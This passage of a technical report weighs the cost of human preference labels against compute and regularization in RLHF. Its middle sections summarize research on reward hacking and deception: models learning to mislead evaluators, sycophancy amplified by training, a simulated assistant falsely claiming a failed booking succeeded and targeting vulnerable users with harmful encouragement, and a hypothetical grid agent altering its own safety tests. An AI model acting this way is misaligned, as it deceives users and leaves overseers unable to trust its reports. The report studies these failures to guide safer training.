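Lambert, who has bought human data at the AI company Hugging Face, says even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. A developer who wants 1,000 comparisons of current outputs would spend $1,000 to $10,000, plus setup costs. Vendors have limited supply and favor large budgets and well-known customers, so this developer will probably have to use a crowdsourcing platform or hire labelers directly.

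The buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions before labeling starts. Lambert says the first weekly batches are mainly for calibration and that buyers throw out much of this data. Teams hope the labels will improve their model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working training pipeline may reach the last weeks still paying people to compare outputs from a model it does not trust. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they owed only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. This is one practitioner's account, but few others have published one.

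Weekly deliveries suit methods that work in rounds. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, the gains shrank after about three rounds, and a six-week contract leaves time for three or four rounds after calibration. Weekly deliveries are too infrequent for the DeepMind active selection algorithm, which updates the model after every 64 labels.

A standing team can come much closer to that pace. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project had fewer than 20 trained labelers and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 64 per working hour. At that rate, they could supply 20,000 labels in about eight weeks, with an update every hour. The developer would have to keep the current policy running to generate new pairs and would have little time to check each batch before training on it.

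Users are the fastest source of preference labels. Some products show two answers and ask which is better, as ChatGPT has done. Lambert notes that companies might use these choices only to evaluate models, not to train them. Users also can't reliably judge some answers, such as advice about stopping a prescribed drug.

### What developers disclose

Early accounts from Anthropic and Meta describe buying preference labels in rounds over several stages of training. In Anthropic's 2022 work, labelers talked with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-point scale, which Anthropic reduced to a win or loss for training. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages, according to Lambert. It isn't clear from these accounts how much each round gained over a single large purchase.

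More than 6,400 people from 77 countries helped label NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, through Scale AI and the translation company Translated. Those labeling science questions needed a relevant degree, and those labeling code needed software engineering experience. Each person compared two answers on a six-point scale, or rejected both, and wrote a short reason. For each comparison, NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed widely. The final 40,476 comparisons therefore required at least 121,000 judgments.

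This dataset shows how to run quality control, but a developer who trains on it is using offline labels rather than labeling current outputs. Its responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, when labeling began, and NVIDIA released the labels in March 2025.

Outsiders have little basis for judging how often the developers of recent leading models buy fresh labels, or whether they first try a stronger penalty. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Raghavendra and colleagues note that developers of leading models usually do not publish what they pay for human labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues had to rely on job advertisements to argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still value human specialists.

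### Labels against compute

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that spending on labels in 2024 was 3.1 times spending on compute. They compared the total estimated revenue of major labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

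The labeling total includes the labeling companies' revenue from all customers and every kind of data, while the compute total leaves out failed runs, research experiments and the cost of building data centers. Both differences make labels look more expensive relative to compute. The labeling total also leaves out the labeling that AI companies do in-house, which makes labels look less expensive, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they do.

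Zhu and Kang also give two examples that depend on an assumed price of $100 per human-labeled data point. In one, the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 data points and $500,000 of compute in reinforcement learning, so labels would have cost 28 times as much as compute. At $1 each, the labels would have cost $140,000, less than a third of the compute cost. The data points were also training problems, not preference labels. The estimate supports the claim that expert data can be a major expense, but it is weak evidence about the price of ordinary comparisons.

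Wang, Verma and colleagues measured the compute cost of training small models directly and found that it was between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example, thousands of times less than a human label. At the top of that range, one DPO run on 20,000 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model costs $6. A developer at this scale can try dozens of penalty strengths for the price of a few hundred labels. However, these runs used a cheap method that trains only a few added parameters, and the costs exclude engineering and the search for good settings. Reinforcement learning on a large model can cost far more. MiniMax-M1's compute, for example, cost as much as one of Lambert's smaller labeling contracts.

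### Demonstrations or comparisons

The same money could buy demonstrations, which are example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues used more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to find the best way to split a budget between demonstrations and comparisons. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, spending everything on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best share for comparisons generally grew, often to about three quarters. On three of four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of the budget spent on demonstrations performed as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters spent on demonstrations.

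Wang, Verma and colleagues found that the exact split matters much less. On most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best performance. The two results are compatible because performance rises slowly with more data, so making up a small loss from a poor split can take thousands of extra examples. A developer can find a suitable split cheaply on a small model. When Wang, Verma and colleagues did this and chose the middle of the good range, the larger model came within 5% of its best performance in 94% of cases.

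Both studies start from a model with no fine-tuning for the task, whereas the developer with 20,000 comparisons already has a reference policy. More comparisons are the natural way to learn whether people want reassurance. Demonstrations are more useful if the policy almost never writes the ideal reply.

### AI labels as a cheaper substitute

An AI judge can be very cheap. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.06 per comparison with GPT-4 in 2023, and Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 with GPT-4o in February 2025. But a judge that uses an expensive model and a lot of text can lose most of its price advantage over human labelers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with £0.41 for labels from three crowdworkers.

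Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased. Buying more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias. Suppose people prefer a reassuring answer to a plain one 45% of the time, and an AI judge prefers it 65% of the time. A million AI labels would measure the 65% precisely, but the reward model would still learn the wrong preference. *ABC-Align* (2026) makes the same argument and concludes that removing such bias requires an outside anchor, such as human labels.

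AI labels can still produce good policies. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices between summaries less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79%), but human raters preferred the two resulting policies equally often. Combining both kinds of label gave no gain. The combined policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. People had already labeled the dataset that the AI judge labeled, so the AI labels may have added little information.

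An AI judge adds more when it can check something that the labelers cannot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found AI models with search and other tools more reliable than non-expert people on mathematics, code and factual questions. Without such help, a judge can be poor: in *HRLAIF*, a basic method using GPT-3.5 was right on 56% of mathematics comparisons, and a multi-stage method raised this to 80%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also measured how often different methods reproduced its human-verified labels:

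| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples shown to the AI | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the original labels could use AI tools, which probably favors the last two methods. However, a separate test supports the same conclusion. After eight rounds of data improvement, reward models averaged 83 across benchmarks with human guidance and about 74.5 with AI labels alone. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data made almost no difference.

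### Combining human and AI labels

Using human labels to correct the AI judge works better than pooling the two. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that correction produced better-aligned models than a simple mixture. The idea is easiest to see when a developer only wants to measure an average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, analyze the estimate

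$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

where $\tilde s$ is the AI's judgment, $s$ is the human one, and $n$ is much smaller than $N$. Suppose the AI judge prefers the new model's answer to the old model's in 60% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 other pairs, it prefers the new answer 61% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time. The corrected estimate is 60% − 9% = 51%.

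The savings depend on the correlation $\rho$ between human and AI judgments. With the best weighting of the two sources, $n$ human labels are equivalent to at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$. If two models are evenly matched and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time whichever model wins, $\rho$ is 0.6, so 1,000 human labels can be equivalent to about 1,560. This saves $560 at $1 a label, but over $23,000 at the doctor's $42. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, AI labels can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many AI labels the developer buys. This result is about measuring performance, so it applies to an audit batch and not directly to training.

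A developer can also let AI label the easy pairs and send the hard ones to people. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI model labels every pair, a reward model trained on those labels identifies groups of pairs that the AI probably got wrong, and people relabel them. The paper reports that this matched the quality of full human labeling while avoiding most of the human work. *CrowdAgent* (2025) also reduced costs by reserving people for ambiguous cases, though its task was classification, not preference labeling. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) supports the basic idea, because its reward model ranked pairs wrongly more often when it was uncertain. But the method sends those pairs to a stronger AI judge, so it does not test the value of human labels.

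*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives an example budget of $50,000. Half pays for 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, and the rest pays for AI labels at $0.05 each and automatic filtering at $0.01 per pair. The example overspends, because its 500,000 AI labels would use all of the second half and leave nothing for filtering. That half could instead cover 200,000 AI labels and 1.5 million filtered pairs.

Like active selection, routing misses errors that the models share. *Skywork-Reward-V2* kept the original label when two reward models' predictions matched it, but people disagreed with 14% of the labels kept this way. The developer should also pay people to judge a random sample of the pairs that routing classifies as easy.

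## Errors in human judgment that fresh labels carry into training

A random check by people can catch the reward model's mistakes, but not the mistakes that those people make themselves. Labelers may prefer a reassuring answer and regret the choice once they see how the plan turned out. Write $r_{\text{lab}}$ for the reward that describes labelers' actual choices, and $r_{\text{refl}}$ for the one that would describe their choices after they had checked the facts and thought through the consequences. The reward model's error is the sum of two gaps:

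$$r_\phi - r_{\text{refl}} = (r_\phi - r_{\text{lab}}) + (r_{\text{lab}} - r_{\text{refl}})$$

More labels on the right responses bring the reward model closer to the labelers' judgments. They don't correct the errors in those judgments, and the reward model learns to reproduce those errors more exactly.

Experiments with a gold reward model measure only the gap between the trained reward model and the labelers' judgments, because the gold model both supplies the labels and grades the policy. If extra labels raise gold reward in such an experiment, a developer can expect them to produce a policy that labelers like more, but not necessarily one that leaves users better off.

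### Why more labelers may not help

Suppose the plain answer is better than the reassuring one, and the developer chooses between them by majority vote within a group of labelers. In one group, labelers usually recognize the better answer but make independent mistakes, so each picks the plain answer 70% of the time. In another, labelers enjoy reassurance, and each picks the plain answer only 40% of the time.

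| Labelers per comparison | Vote is right, independent slips | Vote is right, shared liking for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

With unlimited labels from the second group, the reward model scores reassuring answers $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points above the alternative, although they should score below it. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ then raises the share of reassuring answers from 0.1% to 5.5%.

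Fresh labels can even do harm here. With 40 relevant comparisons, the 95% interval for reassurance's advantage runs from about −0.23 to 1.04, so a pessimistic developer does not reward it. With 4,000, the interval starts at 0.34, so the same developer is no longer uncertain enough to keep the policy from learning to reassure.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this situation with unlimited labels and exact optimization. They consider users who express a false belief, and divide answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. If the reference policy agrees with probability $p$, training changes that probability by

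$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$.

When optimization is weak, whether training increases or decreases agreement depends on the average log-odds that agreement beats correction. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time against 90% of corrections, but only 1% of the time against the other 10%, which are unusually tactful. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative. Some apparent bias toward agreement may therefore be a dislike of clumsy corrections, in which case better-written corrections would reduce it.

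Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement. For each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment confirms that optimization amplifies a reward model's bias toward agreement, but it can't show how much of that bias came from the labelers, because the reward models also had limited training data and other errors.

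### Models that persuade evaluators of wrong answers

A policy may also learn to make its errors harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs.

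The team trained the reading model against either a reward model for that task or a general one fitted to public chat preferences. It rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, to imitate how evaluators had checked code in a pilot study. 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which answers came from the trained model.

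| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

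Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and traced much of the result to what they consider major bugs. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not reward correct answers, and the policy could raise its score only by sounding right. The policy also saw only the beginning of the passage, and by GPT-4o's estimate, nearly nine in ten questions could not be answered from that part.

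Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and a newer policy, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70% during training. With the newer policy and prompts but the old truncated passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two experiments. In reply, Wen and colleagues defended withholding the full passage as a realistic way to simulate evaluators who have no time to read long documents.

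The original experiment shows that people approve more wrong answers when training rewards persuasiveness and nothing in the process checks the facts, but it is poor evidence for how often this happens in a well-built pipeline. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence of the risk. It found that after RLHF more than 80% of responses received an evaluator's top rating, while unverified claims, empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements became more common on its Marketplace benchmark.

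### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows that fresh feedback can favor errors in a deployed model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back three days later. The model had been validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

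One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

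Before release, OpenAI collected fresh human preferences by giving the new model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The users liked it. Evaluations on fixed datasets also looked good, though no evaluation required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had misgivings about the model's behavior, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

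A developer could easily repeat this mistake with an audit batch. If the audit's judges like reassurance as much as the people who supplied the training labels, the reward model will predict the judges' choices well and pass the audit.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and then restored the earlier version. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback, add sycophancy tests to the release process and let volunteers try some models earlier. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when user tests look good. The last commitment matters most here because it lets a few careful judgments outweigh many quick ones.

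### Training on users' reactions

User feedback is attractive because it is free and arrives quickly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) simulates what might happen when a developer trains on it repeatedly. Language models played the users, and the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the conversations that received the most positive and most negative feedback.

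In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users reacted badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior such as drug abuse, and the model learned to give it. The model's harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had received safety training.

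More worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while advising everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would include about 20 with such users, but a test whose prompts lack these background details may include none.

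Two attempts at prevention worked poorly. Mixing in existing safety data improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when that data made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

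The simulation shows what a model can learn in training if some users react this way, but it gives little evidence of how many real users do. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid labeler who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on labelers in general. That is a reason to pay for labels even when user ratings are free.

### Rare and severe failures

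Labelers with perfect judgment would still miss failures that they never see. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is about stopping a prescribed drug, and the policy gives dangerous advice on a tenth of those prompts. A service that gives a million answers a day would then give about ten dangerous ones. A random set of 20,000 comparisons of the policy's current outputs would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no dangerous answers. Even if the reward model ranked every pair with a dangerous answer wrongly, its average accuracy would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points.

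A larger random sample is a slow way to show that failures are rare. If a developer checks $n$ random answers and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers without a failure. At the doctor's $42 per judgment, that would cost about $12.6 million.

Comparisons also discard information about severity. If people reject a lethal answer 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores it 4.6 points below the alternative. A garbled but harmless answer that people reject equally often is also scored 4.6 points below its alternative. The scores measure how reliably people choose between answers, so a developer who cares about the size of the harm has to add that separately.

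The theorem by Marklund and colleagues covers a more extreme case, where a highly capable agent maximizes a fixed, imperfect reward function. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. These changes reduce recorded outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

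They prove that a safe reward function must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

bits of information about what people want, with logarithms in base 2. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest average value that counts as safe, on a scale with a maximum of 1. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the value that results when the agent maximizes an uninformed reward function. $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $p$ is the best chance that the agent can bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. As an invented example, $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p$ of one in a million give 2.3 million bits. The developer's 20,000 comparisons supply at most 20,000, and fewer if the labelers are biased, because only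 information about people's real preferences counts.

The assumptions are strong:

- The agent knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a reward that depends only on outcomes.
- The value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so a judgment about one blackout gives no information about the next. Values are also independent of which outcomes the agent can reach.
- The developer fixes the reward function before the agent learns about its environment.

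Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by grouping similar outcomes that share one value. They argue that the information requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in a group are all reachable in the same circumstances. This is doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent can nearly always find some safe way to keep the power on, and if people's judgments covered all those ways at once, $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound would drop to about 2 bits. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends mostly on how well human judgments generalize, which the theorem takes as given.

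Because of the last assumption, the theorem shows the danger of strongly optimizing a fixed reward model but does not cover a developer who keeps collecting labels as the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues suggest such collection as a possible remedy and leave its analysis to future work. Their result in favor of limits shows only that some reward function and some limit together do better than an uninformed policy. It does not identify the limit or guarantee that the developer's own reward model would work.

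### Remedies for different errors

When labelers choose badly because they cannot check an answer, the developer should pay for better judgments before paying for more of them. Labelers may need the source document, more time or a full set of software tests. In a separate check by Wen and colleagues, models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong. AI assistants can help by writing tests or pointing out flaws, but they can also introduce the biases found in AI labels. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that few studies had tested such help on errors made deliberately hard to spot. For choices that people later regret, *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback with simulated hindsight.

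Some labelers will still prefer reassurance when they have all the facts. The developer can measure this by having ordinary labelers and experts judge the same comparisons. Suppose ordinary labelers prefer the reassuring answer in 60% of 200 pairs, and doctors prefer it in 40%. The 20-point difference is about four times its standard error, and the doctors' work costs about $8,400 before setup. If the bias is real, the developer can use expert labels for that kind of prompt. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that people who label answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they hold the misconceptions their prompts express. Having other people label the answers would avoid this, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

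Explicit rules suit faults that a developer can describe and detect. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from every agreeing answer whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. In the example with two kinds of answer, $\lambda$ is 0.41 points, exactly the labelers' bias. The developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, however, and training will exploit its errors. The booking model that stopped lying and began discouraging customers shows how a policy can satisfy a narrow rule and still fail the user.

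For rare dangers that the developer can name, targeted collection is far cheaper than random sampling. Doctors could judge answers to 300 realistic prompts about stopping a prescribed drug for $12,600. If they found no dangerous advice, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of dangerous answers would be 1% for that topic. Because the topic makes up one prompt in 10,000, it would then account for at most about one dangerous answer per million answers overall. A random sample would need about 3 million answers to establish the same limit. Targeted collection gives no assurance about dangers that nobody thought to include.

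For the remaining errors, which nobody can describe in advance or judge reliably, a tighter limit on optimization is the better choice, especially if mistakes are irreversible. It restrains the policy without anyone having to identify the fault. With the biased labelers from the first example, doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 reduces the share of reassuring answers from 5.5% to 0.8%, while more labels from the same people would leave it unchanged.

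But a tight limit also preserves the reference policy's faults, as in the earlier example of leaked private information. In the political conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated, the model was highly sycophantic even before they trained it on user feedback. Shapira and colleagues' correction has the same weakness, since it only holds agreement at the reference policy's level. If that policy endorses a fifth of users' false beliefs, the corrected policy will too. Correcting an existing fault requires better judgments or an explicit rule, and a limit loose enough for training to act on them.

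A limit also becomes ineffective if the developer keeps resetting the reference policy. If the policy with 5.5% reassuring answers becomes the new reference and the developer trains again with $\beta = 0.1$, that share rises to 77%. Before resetting the reference, a developer should have people with better information than the original labelers check the policy for faults.

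## Working out which option to choose

There is no industry standard for when to buy labels and when to regularize harder. This procedure combines published results with ordinary statistics, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The developer measures how often the reward model agrees with people, works out what kind of fault would explain the result, and calculates how many labels are worth their price. Where mistakes would be serious, the developer also requires more evidence before loosening any limit.

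### Buying an audit batch

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a high proxy reward is not enough evidence that training has worked, so the developer also needs held-out human judgments. In an audit batch, people compare random pairs of the current policy's outputs, and the developer counts how often the reward model gives the answer they chose a higher score. Ackermann and colleagues define accuracy the same way, with a gold reward in place of people. In their two-dimensional toy task, accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell.

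If the reward model's accuracy is $p$, the 95% margin of error from $n$ comparisons is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy near 60% and a margin of 5 points,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 370$$

Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs. The 370 pairs should come from 370 different prompts. If the developer instead took ten pairs from each of 37 prompts, and results within a prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the batch would be equivalent to only about 130 independent comparisons.

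An accuracy of 62% means little by itself. The developer needs three more figures to interpret it:

- the reward model's accuracy on old pairs that it did not train on
- how often two people agree about the current pairs
- how often two people agree about the old pairs

Two people judge each current pair, and one new person judges each of 370 old pairs that already have a label. The developer should also buy 370 comparisons between the current policy and an earlier checkpoint, because the reward model's accuracy doesn't show whether the policy has become worse. The developer's colleagues preferred the earlier checkpoint in 58 of 100 pairs, which could have been chance. The same share of 370 pairs would give a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 63%, which excludes an even split.

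That makes 1,480 judgments. At the earlier example prices, they would cost about $6,600 for ordinary chat and $67,000 for medical advice, including $5,000 for setup. The judges should resemble the original labelers and follow the same instructions. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy may reflect only a change in who is judging.

### Correcting for pairs that are hard to tell apart

Training often makes a policy's answers more alike. People's choices between them then split more evenly, so the reward model's accuracy falls even if it models their preferences as well as before.

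A rough correction assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Let $g$ be how often the reward model matches one person's choice, and $h$ how often two people agree. The share of pairs in which the reward model picks the more popular answer is then

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2h - 1}}$$

To see why, suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular answer in each pair. Two people then agree with probability $h = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so $\sqrt{2h-1} = 2q - 1$. If the reward model picks the more popular answer with probability $t$, it agrees with one person with probability $tq + (1-t)(1-q)$. Solving for $t$ gives the formula.

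The table shows two invented audits with the same accuracy on current outputs.

| | Old pairs | Current pairs, people split more often | Current pairs, people agree as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model matches one person | 72% | 62% | 62% |
| Two people agree | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Reward model picks the more popular answer | 81% | 77% | 67% |

If people disagree more often than before, most of the 10-point drop comes from harder pairs, and the remaining 4 points are within the margin of error. If people agree as often as before, the corrected drop is 14 points, more than three times its standard error, so the reward model has become less reliable.

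Published drops can be smaller than that. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, while translating the prompts lowered it only to 70.3%. With 370 current pairs and 2,000 held-out old ones, an audit would detect the larger drop about 70% of the time and would usually miss the smaller one.

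### Reading the result

| What the audit shows | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected accuracy is lower only on current outputs | The old labels don't cover what the policy now writes | Label current outputs |
| Accuracy is low on old and current pairs, though people agree | Too few labels, careless labels or too small a reward model | Get more or better labels, or train a larger reward model |
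| People disagree on old and current pairs | Unclear instructions or real differences in taste | Clarify the instructions and relabel a sample |
| Accuracy is good on both, the KL divergence is small and the policy beats the earlier checkpoint | The penalty is holding back useful changes | Loosen the penalty |

When accuracy is low everywhere, two cheap training runs help identify the cause. The developer trains one reward model on half the labels and a larger one on all of them. If the larger model is clearly better, the developer can switch to it without waiting for new data. If the model with half the labels is clearly worse than the original, more labels will probably help.

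When people disagree, the developer can ask them to explain their choices on 50 disputed pairs. If some rewarded brevity and others rewarded detail, the instructions should specify which matters more. If they understood the task the same way but prefer different answers, more labels will only measure the split more precisely.

Good accuracy in an audit applies only to the outputs that people judged. Loosening the penalty will change the outputs, so the developer should loosen it in small steps and repeat the audit after each one.

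Comparing current outputs only with each other can also miss a fault that nearly all of them share. If 99% of answers are reassuring, few pairs will test whether the reward model overrates reassurance. The developer should also check the reward model on the pairs that compare the current policy with the earlier checkpoint. If the reward model scores the current policy higher in 90% of those pairs but people prefer it in only 42%, training has gone too far, even if the reward model's accuracy on pairs of current outputs looks fine. No pattern in the table reveals an error that the labelers share.

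Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. Liu and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench, a public test of accuracy on preference pairs, had little or no correlation (between −0.4 and 0.4) with best-of-n results. They also cite a finding that a more accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively if it gives all the policy's outputs similar scores. An audit uses the policy's own outputs, so it should be more relevant than a public test, but the developer still needs the direct comparison with an earlier checkpoint.

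### How many labels to buy

If the audit shows a need for more labels, the developer can estimate how much they would help with the rule that Aouad and colleagues tested, in which the best achievable gold reward grows as $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. To find $b$, the developer trains reward models on, say, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 of the existing labels, removing whole prompts to make the smaller sets. The developer then optimizes against each model, records the highest gold reward reached, and fits the curve.

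Let $V$ be the value in dollars of raising average gold reward by one unit, here one standard deviation, and let $c$ be the price of one more label. Buying labels is worthwhile until the next one adds only as much value as it costs:

$$\frac{Vb}{2M\sqrt{\ln M}} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M\sqrt{\ln M} = \frac{Vb}{2c}$$

With invented values of $V$ = $1 million and $b$ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 50,000 at $5 a label, and the best total is about 16,000 labels. At $0.50 a label, the best total is about 145,000 labels. The total cost falls only from $80,000 to $72,500, because the lower price justifies about nine times as many labels.

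$M$ includes labels the developer already has. With 20,000 labels, the next one is worth $3.97, so buying more makes sense at $0.50 each but not at $5.

$V$ and $b$ are both hard to know. Only their product matters, so the same percentage error in either has the same effect. The next table assumes that the true values are those in the example and that labels cost $5 each.

| Estimate of $V$ or $b$ | Labels the rule recommends | Value lost by following it |
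|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true value | 1,800 | $115,000 |
| Half | 8,300 | $15,000 |
| Correct | 16,000 | $0 |
| Double | 31,000 | $23,000 |
| Ten times | 145,000 | $477,000 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of two changes the number of labels a lot but does fairly little harm. Being off by a factor of ten does a lot of harm, especially if the developer overestimates. The first row is only a rough guide, since Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than guessing with so few labels.

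Estimating $b$ to within a factor of two is hard because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.80 to 3.15 between 2,500 and 20,000 labels, so the developer has to infer the slope from small differences in reward. If people judged the four policies, a standard error of 0.125 on $b$ would take about 15,000 comparisons (assuming that one standard deviation of gold reward equals one Bradley-Terry point), nearly as many as the rule recommends buying. A practical alternative is to measure the gains with a stronger reward model, though the estimate may inherit that model's errors.

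The formula also leaves out fixed costs. A $500,000 contract for 500,000 labels would raise the developer's total from 20,000 to 520,000. At the example values, the improvement would be worth about $240,000, less than half the price.

The rule covers only labels of the kind already collected. Labels on current outputs should be worth more when the audit finds a fault in those outputs, so the developer can treat the rule's result as a cautious estimate.

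### Dividing a budget among prompts, samples and labels

Tang and colleagues analyze the related question of how to divide a computing budget between prompts and responses. They bound the difference between a policy's measured score and its true objective by the sum of three errors. One comes from sampling a limited number of prompts and responses, one from the reward model's mistakes on current outputs, and one from clipping extreme log-ratios in the KL penalty.

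With $n$ prompts and $s$ responses to each, the sampling error is at most proportional to

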